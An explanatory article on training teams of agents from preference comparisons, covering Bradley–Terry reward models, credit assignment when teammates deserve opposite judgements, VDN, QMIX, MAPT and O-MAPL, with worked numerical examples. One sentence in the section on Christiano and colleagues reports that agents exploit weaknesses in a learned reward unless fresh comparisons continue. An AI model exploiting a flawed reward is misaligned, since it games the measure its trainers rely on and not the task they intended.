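# Learning separate preferences for each agent when team members in the same step deserve opposite judgements

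## What does it mean to train a team of agents from preferences?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in an environment they share. An agent may be a robot, a unit in a computer game or a language model with a role in a larger system. Usually a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the team's behaviour, and the agents learn to collect as much reward as they can. In preference-based training, a judge compares two samples of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm uses many such choices to build the reward function that the agents train on. With a single agent, the judge's choice clearly applies to that agent. In a team, one member may act well while another acts badly at the same moment, and a judgement of the whole team does not show which member did which.

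*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to replace hand-written reward rules. A sparse reward, given only when the team reaches a milestone, leaves the agents without guidance for most of the task. A dense reward gives feedback at every step, but writing one takes detailed knowledge of the domain, and more of it when team members have different jobs. The paper's example is an exploration team in which some robots roam and others stand guard, where it is easy to misjudge how much each job should count. Some qualities, such as fluid teamwork, have no obvious formula. People can often pick the better of two clips even when they can't write a formula for what makes it better.

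### The cooperative game

The usual mathematical model of a team is the fully cooperative Markov game. In the version that Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) use in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, it has these parts:

- $N$ agents and a set $S$ of states;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
- a rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that gives the probability of each next state;
- one reward function $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for everybody;
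- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

At each step, all agents choose an action at the same time, and these actions form the joint action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the team receives a single reward $R$. The old state, the joint action and the new state make up a transition. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find policies that together maximise the expected sum of $\gamma^t R$ over all steps $t$. The setting is called cooperative only because the agents share this reward and have no individual rewards.

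If every agent could see the full state, a central program could treat the team as one large agent whose actions are the joint actions, solve that problem, and give each member its part. The computation grows quickly with team size, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. In most applications, each agent also sees only part of the state, such as a robot that has only its own sensor readings. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the standard formal treatment, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It adds a set of observations for each agent and the probability of each observation, and each agent must choose its actions using only its own history $h_i$ of past actions and observations. Solving the fully observable problem exactly takes time polynomial in its size,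 but solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, so practical methods approximate.

Training, however, need not impose the limits that agents face during execution. It often takes place in a simulator or a laboratory, where, as Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) point out in *QMIX*, the full state is available and the agents can communicate freely. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may therefore use any information, including the full state and the other agents' policies, provided that each finished policy runs on its own agent's history alone. Amato observes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea, and he includes in it the use of any information that is available during learning but not during execution. A judge of the agents' behaviour is part of training, so the judge may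 watch the whole team even if no agent can.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed a three-part training loop for single agents, which the multi-agent methods build on.

1. The agent acts in its environment. The algorithm cuts short segments, each a stretch of consecutive steps, out of the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
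2. A neural network $\hat r$, the reward model, learns to predict these answers.
3. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the output of $\hat r$ in place of a reward, and its new behaviour supplies new segments for the judge.

The segments in the experiments lasted one or two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and between half an hour and five hours per task. The agent learned simulated robot locomotion and Atari games with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. The method needed new comparisons throughout training to stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

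The second part needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score and makes the probability of preferring one item depend on the difference between the scores. For two segments $x$ and $x'$, with $g(x) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$ as the sum of predicted rewards over the observations and actions in $x$, it reads

$$P(x \succ x') = \frac{e^{g(x)}}{e^{g(x)} + e^{g(x')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g(x) - g(x'))}}.$$

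Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. Write $\mu = 1$ if the judge chose $x$, $\mu = 0$ if the judge chose $x'$, and $\mu = 0.5$ for a tie. Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(x, x', \mu)} \Big[ \mu \log P(x \succ x') + (1 - \mu) \log P(x' \succ x) \Big].$$

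Suppose the model scores $x$ one point above $x'$. If the judge also chose $x$, the pair adds about 0.31 to the loss. If the judge chose $x'$, it adds about 1.31, and the next update narrows or reverses the lead. Christiano and colleagues corrected the plain formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because the chance of human error does not fall to zero as the difference between two clips grows.

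Two consequences of the formula matter for teams. First, predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them, as Lambert (2025) explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A fitted reward therefore has no natural zero, and a positive value does not by itself mean that the behaviour was good. Second, a comparison gives information only about the sum $g(x)$, so the network has to learn from many overlapping comparisons which step in the segment earned the preference.

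We can extend preference learning from one agent to a team by keeping both formulas and changing what the judge ranks. A team preference ranks two segments for the whole team, and a single reward model learns from it with the state and the joint action as input. A per-agent preference ranks the same two segments for one named agent $i$ and has its own label $\mu^i$. In the simplest design, each agent also gets its own reward model $\hat r^i$. Team preferences are also called "global", and per-agent preferences are also called "local" or "agent-specific". The judge can also compare items other than segments. For example, Lin and colleagues have the judge compare two states and say which is closer to the goal.

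The mathematics does not depend on who or what judges. When people supply the comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and when a language model supplies them, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one output with the probability that an AI system does. A scripted rule can also be the judge. Christiano and colleagues ran part of their experiments with a program that looked up the true reward and always chose the segment with more of it, and Mu and colleagues allow for automated scripts or rules of thumb in place of experts. A result obtained with such a script shows that the learning procedure works when the answers are right, but not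 that a person or a language model would give those answers.

The mathematics may be the same whether a human or a language model judges, but the costs and errors differ. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one comparison costs about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a language model. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but the reward model reproduces a consistent bias. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found the two kinds of feedback about equally effective for summarisation and for helpful and harmless dialogue. In those tasks the judge rates the output of one model, so the result doesn't show how well a language model can tell which of several teammates helped.

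### Who earned the reward?

That last problem is a form of credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a team result. It is much older than preference-based training and arises whenever several agents learn from one shared score. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) give the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. One of them becomes the better shot. When the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. Sunehag and colleagues call such a player a lazy agent. Letting each player learn separately from the team's goals causes a different problem, because players are then rewarded for things a teammate did out of their sight.

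Their answer, the value decomposition network (VDN), leaves the team reward as it is and splits the estimate of future reward instead. Let $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ stand for the total reward the team can expect after joint action $\mathbf{a}$, given the agents' histories $\mathbf{h}$. VDN writes it as a sum with one term per agent,

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

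and trains the sum against the reward $r$ that the team actually received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, $r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i', a_i')$. The error flows back through the sum into every agent's network, so nobody has to supply individual rewards. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest $Q_i$, and because the terms simply add up, these separate choices also maximise the total. QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, loosens the sum. A mixing network combines the $Q_i$ into a team value $Q_{tot}$, under the sole condition that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's ($\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$). Separate choices still agree with the best joint choice, and the combination can now be non-linear and vary with the state. On combat tasks in the game StarCraft II, QMIX learned faster than VDN and reached better results.

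Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent every team value exactly. Suppose two robots choose between two doors and receive a reward of 1 if they take different doors and 0 if they take the same one. A sum of individual terms cannot reproduce these rewards, because the two good outcomes would have to total 2 and the two bad ones 0, yet both totals add the same four terms, one for each robot at each door. QMIX can come closer than VDN, but it also fails when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does in the same step. Amato stresses that the individual term $Q_i$ does not estimate any particular expected reward and can take whatever value makes the sum correct. It is useful for choosing actions, but should be treated cautiously as a judgement of the agent.

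Sparse rewards make this harder. Both methods extract the individual terms from the team reward. If that reward stays at zero until the task is complete, there is nothing to divide, and long stretches of useful and useless behaviour look alike. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which QMIX performed poorly under such rewards. A reward model fitted to preferences can supply a number at every step, which is a large part of its appeal for teams. This eases the lack of feedback but doesn't determine how to divide the feedback among the agents.

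### Three kinds of conflict

Research on preferences uses the word "conflict" for several situations that call for different remedies.

Two people may rank the same pair of clips differently, or one language model may give different answers when asked twice. Lambert reports several studies that found language models to be inconsistent evaluators, biased toward their own outputs. Such disagreement is about how reliable the labels are, and it is as likely with one agent as with twenty. The Bradley–Terry fit can account for some of it, because if the answers on a pair split evenly, the loss for that pair is smallest when the two scores are equal.

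Agents can also have different reward functions. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study general-sum Markov games, in which each player $i$ has its own reward function $r_i$ and each pair of trajectories has a separate Bradley–Terry label for each player. The players have no shared reward to maximise, so the goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. They prove that data from equilibrium play alone is not enough to find one. The data must also cover what happens when a single player deviates, because otherwise it is impossible to tell whether that player would have gained.

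Finally, agents who share one goal can deserve opposite judgements. Lin and colleagues describe a case where agent $i$ takes a correct action and agent $j$ an incorrect one in the same transition. A judge of $i$ should then rank the later state above the earlier one, and a judge of $j$ should do the reverse. In a single ranking of the team, the two contributions can cancel. Nobody's interests conflict here, and every competent observer might agree on both judgements. Only this third situation raises the question of separate preferences within a cooperative team, and "opposite judgements" refers only to it from here on.

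Opposed interests and opposite judgements can look the same in a data file, since both consist of one label per agent for each pair. They differ in what the judge was asked. For example, a robot might occupy the only charging point while a teammate with an urgent delivery runs out of power. A judge would favour this outcome if asked which is better for that robot's own battery, but would disapprove if asked whether the robot helped the team.

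## Why does one ranking of the whole team fail when its members deserve opposite judgements?

Lin and colleagues object to team rankings because one agent's helpful action and another's harmful action can cancel out. The resulting state is ambiguous, so it is hard for a language model to rank when it has to consider both agents at once. A reward model trained on such rankings then gives no clear reward for many steps, which defeats much of its purpose.

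### Two agents in one transition

Lin and colleagues give no numbers, but an invented example shows how two agents' contributions can cancel. Suppose a judge compares the states before and after a step, and the step changes the state's Bradley–Terry score by the sum of the two agents' contributions. Both agents receive this change in score as their reward for the step.

| Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Probability that the judge prefers the later state | Reward for A and for B |
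|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.88 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.73 | +1 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.27 | −1 |

When A contributes +1 and B contributes −1, the judge picks the later state half the time and the reward is zero, so neither A's good action is rewarded nor B's bad action penalized. With +2 and −1, B receives +1 for an action that set the team back. With +1 and −2, A receives a penalty for a good action. If the judge ranked the +2 and −1 transition for B alone, the probability of preferring the later state would be 0.27 and B's reward would be −1.

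The reward model scores the team correctly in all of these cases. When one agent contributes +1 and the other −1, the team ends up no better or worse off, so the correct team reward is zero. The problem arises when A and B each use that zero to judge their own action.

Hand-written team rewards have the same weakness, as Lin and colleagues show with their test environments. In Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to push a ball from right to left. If the ball rolls to the right, all five receive a penalty, including any that moved correctly. In a second environment, two agents have to trigger two switches to unlock a door, and both earn a point whenever either of them triggers one. If one agent learns to do this before the other, it may trigger both switches, and its idle teammate still earns two points.

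### From an uncertain judge to a missing reward

The claim that ambiguity makes the reward sparse rests on an earlier result about single agents. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked a language model the same question several times and measured its confidence by the share of matching answers. If a share $c$ of the answers favours the later state, the loss for that pair is smallest when the later state's score exceeds the earlier state's by $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. When the answers are evenly split, this gap is zero, so a reward equal to the difference between the scores is also zero.

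Lin and colleagues illustrated this in a grid world where an agent has to unlock doors to reach a goal. The scores rose smoothly along the route when every ranking was fully consistent, but were the same at every location when all the rankings were split evenly. When only the rankings in one area were split, the scores outside it still rose correctly.

For a single agent this is a safety feature, because a judge that can't answer reliably should not steer the agent. In a team, the zero can hide judgements that the judge does make reliably. It may consistently rate A's action as good and B's as bad, yet give inconsistent answers about whether the team is better off.

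Asking for the same ranking again helps only if there is a correct answer. In the same 2024 experiments, rankings that were right 60% of the time, with errors inserted at random, were enough to train a nearly optimal agent once each pair had ten answers, because the majority tended to be right. When two contributions cancel exactly, the pair is tied, so neither answer is right however many times the question is asked.

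An ambiguous transition may also receive a nonzero reward. If the judge answers only once, its answer is effectively a coin flip, and the reward will be close to zero only if the network averages over many similar transitions. The judge may also resolve the ambiguity the same way every time, for instance by always judging the agent nearest the goal. Its answers would then be consistent and the reward would be large, but the reward would reflect only that agent's behaviour.

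### How common are mixed transitions?

Lin and colleagues do not estimate how often teammates deserve opposite judgements, but a rough calculation is easy. Suppose each of $N$ agents acts well with probability $p$, independently of the others. A transition is mixed unless everyone acts well or everyone acts badly, so the probability of a mixed transition is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

If agents act independently and each acts well half the time, as they might early in training, 50% of transitions are mixed for two agents, 75% for three and about 94% for five. The share falls as agents improve, but proportionally less in larger teams. If each agent acts well 90% of the time, 18% of transitions are still mixed for two agents, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Real agents are not independent. Those that share a policy and see similar things tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, which makes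 mixed transitions rarer. Even so, opposite judgements are probably common in team training.

Exact cancellation is less common. If all contributions are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the total is zero in 50% of transitions for two agents, 38% for four and 25% for ten. In a team of five, the total can never be zero, but the reward has the wrong sign for about 31% of individual actions because the teammates' combined contributions outweigh the agent's own. In a team of 101, this rises to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. As teams grow, more of the problem therefore comes from misdirected rewards than before, and less from missing ones.

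### A good agent in the losing segment

The same thing happens when the judge compares two segments. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it global-local preference inconsistency when the team did better in one segment but at least one agent did better in the other. In the paper's illustration, a team of three did better in segment 0, although the third agent did better in segment 1.

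The paper studies offline training, in which the agents learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. These recordings often mix levels of skill. For example, if several people each operate one robot, a skilled operator may be teamed with beginners. In a sample pair of segments from a StarCraft task with five units, three units had the better policy in the first segment and two had it in the second. The team label favours the first segment, so it is wrong for two of the five units.

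A training method that copies only from winning segments discards the good behaviour in the losing segment. Other methods adjust the policies directly, making them more like the winning segment and less like the losing one. If such a method treats all agents alike, it makes the agent that acted well in the losing segment less likely to repeat that behaviour.

Kou and colleagues found some evidence that this push does harm. Their method gives each agent a separate weight, and they compared two ways of setting the weights in the losing segment. When the push fell mainly on the agents that had done badly, the average return on one map was 9.46. When it fell mainly on those that had done well, the return was 6.82. The first version also did better in the other three comparisons. The comparison probably overstates the harm done by an ordinary team ranking, which would push every agent equally.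 The four averages for the worse version also reappear in the paper's test of a different design choice, with two swapped, so one of the tables may contain an error.

These experiments also don't show how common the inconsistency is in practice. Kou and colleagues created it by assigning policies of different quality to different agents. A script then labelled each agent by the quality of its policy, not by what the agent did in the segment. A good policy can perform badly for a few seconds, and these labels would miss that.

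### Why the team signal is right on average

Each example so far covers a single transition or pair. Agents learn from thousands, and over many transitions a shared reward works better than these examples suggest.

If agent A contributes +2 or −2 with equal probability, whatever agent B does, then a bad action by B, which contributes −1, gives a team total of +1 or −3, with an average of −1. A good action, which contributes +1, gives a total of +3 or −1, with an average of +1. B is sometimes rewarded for a bad action, but the difference between the two averages equals the difference between B's own contributions. Cancellation does no lasting harm either. If both agents instead contribute +1 or −1, a good action by B gives a total of +2 or 0 and a bad one gives 0 or −2, so the good action still has the higher average.

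Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) point out in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that giving every agent in a team of language models the shared reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, but adds noise to each agent's update because the reward also depends on random variation in what its teammates do.

A short calculation, separate from any of these papers, shows how much noise. Let the contributions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ be independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let the team total be $T = \sum_j c_j$. Only agent $i$'s own term varies together with $c_i$, so the covariance of $c_i$ and $T$ is $\sigma^2$. The variance of $T$ is $N\sigma^2$. The correlation between an agent's contribution and the team total is therefore

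$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma\sqrt{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The correlation between the team's total and one agent's contribution is 0.71 for two agents, 0.45 for five, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. It is always positive, so the total contains some information about each agent, but in a team of a hundred each member accounts for only 1% of the total's variance.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, express the same problem in terms of training data. They approximate the variance of an agent's gradient estimate as

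$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}},$$

where the first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from its teammates' actions. To keep the error constant, the amount of data per update has to grow with the team. If the two variances are equal, a hundred agents need about twenty times as much as five. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* draws a bleaker conclusion. That 2023 paper includes a theorem that agents with a shared reward become unable to assign credit properly as team size grows without limit. The calculation above agrees about the limit, but for a team of fixed size it leaves a signal that enough data can recover.

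A single ranking may do little harm in small teams. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, nine agents learned faster from a signal based on each agent's contribution than from a shared reward, but the experiments found no clear difference between the methods with three agents.

### Where averaging breaks down

The reassuring result depends on contributions that add up. If the team succeeds only when all its members choose correctly at the same moment, an agent's good choice almost never makes a difference, because somebody else has chosen wrongly. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent in which the probability of an update in the right direction falls exponentially with team size, which is far worse than $1/\sqrt{N}$. Noisier updates don't explain this, because the variance of the gradient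 shrinks in this game. The paper describes the example as somewhat artificial, but many team tasks contain steps that several agents must get right together.

Averaging also requires each agent to appear alongside a fair mixture of good and bad teammates. The agents' own random exploration helps provide this mixture during live training, but a fixed set of recordings may not. If the skilled robot operator always worked with beginners, that operator's best moves would appear mostly in losing segments. The team label would then be wrong about those moves on average, and more recordings of the same groups would not correct the error. Kou and colleagues had only 500 labelled pairs for each map, so their agents also had little opportunity to average out ordinary noise. A team ranking is therefore most likely to cause serious harm in offline training.

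### What a better judge or more data can fix

Ranking a whole team fails partly because the judge makes mistakes. Mu and colleagues argue that the task overloads people. In online battle games, for example, an evaluator has to assess attackers, defenders and supporters together even though they have different jobs. A more capable judge, or one with more time, would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but none of these studies measures how many judges make. Mu and colleagues compare their method only with training on the true reward, and Lin and colleagues compare theirs with hand-written rewards and value decomposition. Neither experiment includes a condition in which the same judge ranks the whole team, so neither tests the claim that team rankings are too ambiguous to learn from.

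The noise from teammates would remain even with a perfect judge, but more comparisons reduce it as long as the data contain enough different combinations of good and bad behaviour.

One ranking of the whole team contains little information, however careful the judge. Five agents can act well or badly in 32 different combinations, but a ranking has only two possible answers, or three with ties. With two agents, a team total of +1 may come from contributions of +2 and −1, −1 and +2, or +0.5 each, and all three lead to the same answer. Collecting many outcomes does not help without a record of what each agent did. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical agents and identical distributions of team reward even though one agent's action affects the expected reward only in the first. Their result applies when only the rewards are recorded. If each reward is paired with the actions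 that led to it, the two systems can be distinguished.

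## Can each agent's share be recovered from rankings of the whole team?

Each agent's share can sometimes be recovered from team rankings because the training data also record what every agent did in both segments. If the agents' actions vary enough from one comparison to the next, a model can learn which agent's actions are associated with winning. The main alternative to asking a judge about each agent separately is therefore to keep the team preferences and use the structure of the reward or value model to divide the credit. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) applies this approach to teams of language models, training them on comparisons of whole joint trajectories.

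### A regression with two agents

Suppose agents A and B can each push or wait, and pushing is right for both. A's push adds $c_A = 2$ to the segment's Bradley–Terry score and B's push adds $c_B = 1$. The learning algorithm sees who pushed and which segment won, but doesn't know the two numbers. Let $x_A$ be 1 if A pushed only in the first segment, −1 if A pushed only in the second, and 0 if A did the same in both, and define $x_B$ in the same way. The log-odds that the judge prefers the first segment are then

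$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = c_A x_A + c_B x_B,$$

which is an ordinary logistic regression with two unknowns.

| First segment | Second segment | Log-odds | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B push | only B pushes | $c_A = 2$ | 0.88 |
| A and B push | only A pushes | $c_B = 1$ | 0.73 |
| A and B push | both wait | $c_A + c_B = 3$ | 0.95 |
| only A pushes | only B pushes | $c_A - c_B = 1$ | 0.73 |

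If the two agents' actions vary independently, all these comparisons occur, and with enough of them the regression recovers both numbers without anyone having to judge A or B alone.

Now suppose that exactly one agent pushes in every segment, so that one is right whenever the other is wrong. The only informative comparison left is the one in the last row, and it determines only the difference $c_A - c_B$, which is 1. The true values (2, 1) fit the data, but so do (5, 4), (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the last pair wrongly implies that B should wait. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the difference more precise.

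Each agent's share can therefore be recovered even when the agents deserve opposite judgements, unless their actions always change together in the data. The actions don't have to be fully independent, since the last two rows of the table are enough to solve for both numbers. But more comparisons are needed as $x_A$ and $x_B$ get closer to perfect opposition. By the usual approximation from linear regression, a correlation of −0.9 between them multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 5, and a correlation of −0.99 multiplies it by about 50.

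### What the recordings have to contain

Zhang and colleagues used two one-step games to prove that recordings of equilibrium play are not enough to find a Nash equilibrium. In both games, each player has its own preference label. One player picks a row and wants a high number, and the other picks a column and wants a low one.

| | Game 1, $a_1$ | Game 1, $a_2$ | Game 2, $a_1$ | Game 2, $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
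| $b_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$ in Game 1 and $(a_2, b_2)$ in Game 2. The recordings contain only these two pairs of actions, and both have a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so in either game each pair is equally likely to be labelled as preferred. The Nash gap is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy. For any policy an algorithm returns, the gaps in the two games add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

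This is the regression problem again. In Game 1, switching from $b_2$ to $b_1$ adds 0.5 to the payoff and switching from $a_2$ to $a_1$ subtracts 0.5. In Game 2, both signs are reversed. In the recordings, the players only switch together, so the two effects cancel. If the players were teammates who both wanted a high payoff, each recorded pair would combine one right choice with one wrong choice, and the best pair, $(a_2, b_1)$ in Game 1 or $(a_1, b_2)$ in Game 2, would never appear.

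Recordings in which one player departs from the equilibrium while the others keep to it solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this unilateral coverage. Their guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features $\psi$ of the state and joint action. For an episode of $H$ steps and an equilibrium $\pi^*$, the bound on the policy $\pi$ that their algorithm returns is, with high probability,

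$$\text{Nash-gap}(\pi) \le 4 \max_{i,\,\pi_i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\, \pi^*_{-i}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big[ C_P \, \|\psi(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\|_{(\Sigma^P_h)^{-1}} + C_r \, \|\bar\psi_h(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\|_{(\Sigma^r)^{-1}} \Big].$$

The expectation is over play in which player $i$ uses any policy $\pi_i$ and everyone else plays the equilibrium. The vector $\bar\psi_h$ holds the same features, tagged with the step number. The first norm measures how poorly the recordings cover the situation for the rules of the game, and the second measures this for the rewards. The matrix $\Sigma^r$ is built from differences between the features of two compared trajectories, so a direction in which no pair differed counts as unknown. Apart from logarithmic factors, $C_P$ grows like $dH$ and $C_r$ like $\sqrt{dH}$. The last step of the published proof replaces a sum over players with a maximum, so a factor equal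 to the number of players seems to be missing. The condition on the data stays the same.

The theorem applies only partly to cooperative teams. When the players share one reward, their separate labels are repeated answers to the same question about the team, and the positive half of the result still holds. The negative half relies on a game between opponents. A cooperative team can be treated as one large agent, and Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that recordings of the optimal policy are enough for a single agent to learn it. A team may therefore learn to act well from data that can't be used to determine each agent's share of the credit. Separating the shares requires data with the kind of variation in the regression example.

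Their experiments show how much unilateral data can matter. In Overcooked, where two agents prepare and serve dishes in a small kitchen, expert play alone gave an average return of 3. A dataset of three parts expert play and one part random play gave 35, with a standard deviation of 55. Replacing one of the three expert parts with recordings of one expert paired with one less trained agent raised the return to 222. In a communication task called Reference, adding random play was enough, and in Spread, where agents have to occupy different landmarks, all four datasets did about equally well. All these tests trained the reward models on simulated labels for each agent, so the results are evidence about variety in the data and not about learning from a single team label.

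### Attention across agents, then across time

With a plain regression, someone must decide what counts as an action's contribution, but a neural network can learn this from the recordings. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind, the Multi-Agent Preference Transformer (MAPT). It builds on a single-agent model, *Preference Transformer* (2023), which changes the sum inside the Bradley–Terry formula in two ways. The reward at each step can depend on everything earlier in the segment, and each step has a learned weight, so one decisive moment can count for more than a long uneventful stretch.

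MAPT adds a stage for the agents. Both stages use attention, a mechanism that computes from the items in a list how much each should influence the result. The network first combines the agents' observations and actions within a step, and then combines the steps. In the notation of Kou and colleagues, the score of a segment is

$$g(\sigma) = \sum_{t} w_t \, \text{AGG}\big(\rho(o_{t,1}, a_{t,1}), \dots, \rho(o_{t,N}, a_{t,N})\big),$$

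where $\rho$ scores one agent's observation and action, and $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Simpler models average the agents' scores at the point marked AGG. MAPT puts a Transformer there, so the value of one agent's move can depend on what its teammates are doing. The team label trains the whole network.

According to Zhu and colleagues, MAPT substantially improved performance on cooperative tasks, and its reconstructed rewards closely resembled rewards written by experts. Kou and colleagues dispute the second claim. They plotted MAPT's predicted rewards against the true rewards on MMM2, one of the hardest StarCraft maps in their tests, and concluded that the model had failed to reconstruct the team's reward. In the plot, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the predictions range from about −2 to 6.

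The difference in scale proves little, because preferences don't determine a reward's zero point, and stretching a learned reward doesn't change which segment ranks higher. A poor match in individual steps is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems, since a model can move reward between steps without changing the segment's total. Kou and colleagues don't report a correlation. The plot shows the team's reward, so it doesn't test how MAPT divides credit among agents.

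Kou and colleagues' training results are more informative. With an offline learning algorithm called ICQ, MAPT's rewards led to an average return of 5.80 on the higher-quality of two MMM2 datasets, against 9.14 with the true rewards. The gap was small on the lower-quality dataset, at 6.10 against 6.37. Across all 24 datasets, MAPT beat a Preference Transformer that averages over agents on 10, lost on 12 and tied on 2. Attention across agents therefore brought no consistent benefit, even though both models had extra labels for individual agents.

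A more flexible network can't make up for missing variation. In the regression example where exactly one agent pushes, MAPT could attribute the whole difference to A or to B and predict every ranking equally well either way. Its attention weights would then depend on how training happened to start.

### Learning values directly from rankings

MAPT produces a reward, and a separate algorithm then trains the agents on it, so errors in the reward carry over into the policies. *O-MAPL* (Offline Multi-Agent Preference Learning; Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) removes the separate reward stage. It estimates future team reward directly from the rankings and divides that estimate among the agents.

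The method relies on an identity from "soft" reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from $\mu$, the policy that produced the recordings. A parameter $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected future reward after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, the value of the state is a smooth version of the maximum over actions,

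$$V_{tot}(s) = \beta \log \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a})/\beta},$$

and each $Q_{tot}$ corresponds to exactly one reward function:

$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{tot}(s')\big].$$

O-MAPL puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula where the reward would normally go. Fitting the rankings then yields $Q_{tot}$ itself.

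To divide the credit, O-MAPL writes $Q_{tot}$ as a weighted sum of local terms, $\sum_i w_i q_i(o_i, a_i) + b$, and writes $V_{tot}$ as a weighted sum of local values $v_i(o_i)$. An additional network computes the weights, which cannot be negative, from the joint observation and action. Training repeats three updates:

1. Adjust the $q_i$ and the weights to make the observed rankings more likely.
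2. Adjust the $v_i$ until $V_{tot}$ matches the smooth maximum of $Q_{tot}$.
3. Train each agent to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that were part of a good joint action.

Bui and colleagues chose a linear sum, which is simpler than QMIX's mixing network, for the sake of the first two updates. They prove that the likelihood is concave in the local terms and in the weights, so updating either one with the other fixed cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The loss for the second update is convex in the local values. Neither property holds when the mixing network has two layers. The local terms are themselves neural networks, so the guarantee covers their outputs but not their parameters.

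A concave function can reach its maximum at many points. In the regression where exactly one agent pushes, the likelihood is concave but equally high at every point where $c_A - c_B = 1$. The method's regulariser keeps rewards from growing without limit, but it acts on the team reward, so it doesn't favour one division of that reward between the agents over another.

The third update trains the policy $\pi_i$ of agent $i$ by maximising

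$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ e^{(Q_{tot} - V_{tot})/\beta} \, \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \Big].$$

Bui and colleagues prove that the resulting policies together form the best joint policy among those in which agents choose independently. The proof is short because the logarithm turns a product of individual policies into a sum that can be maximised one agent at a time. This is what they mean by consistency between local and global optima, and it doesn't imply that the credit assigned to each agent is right.

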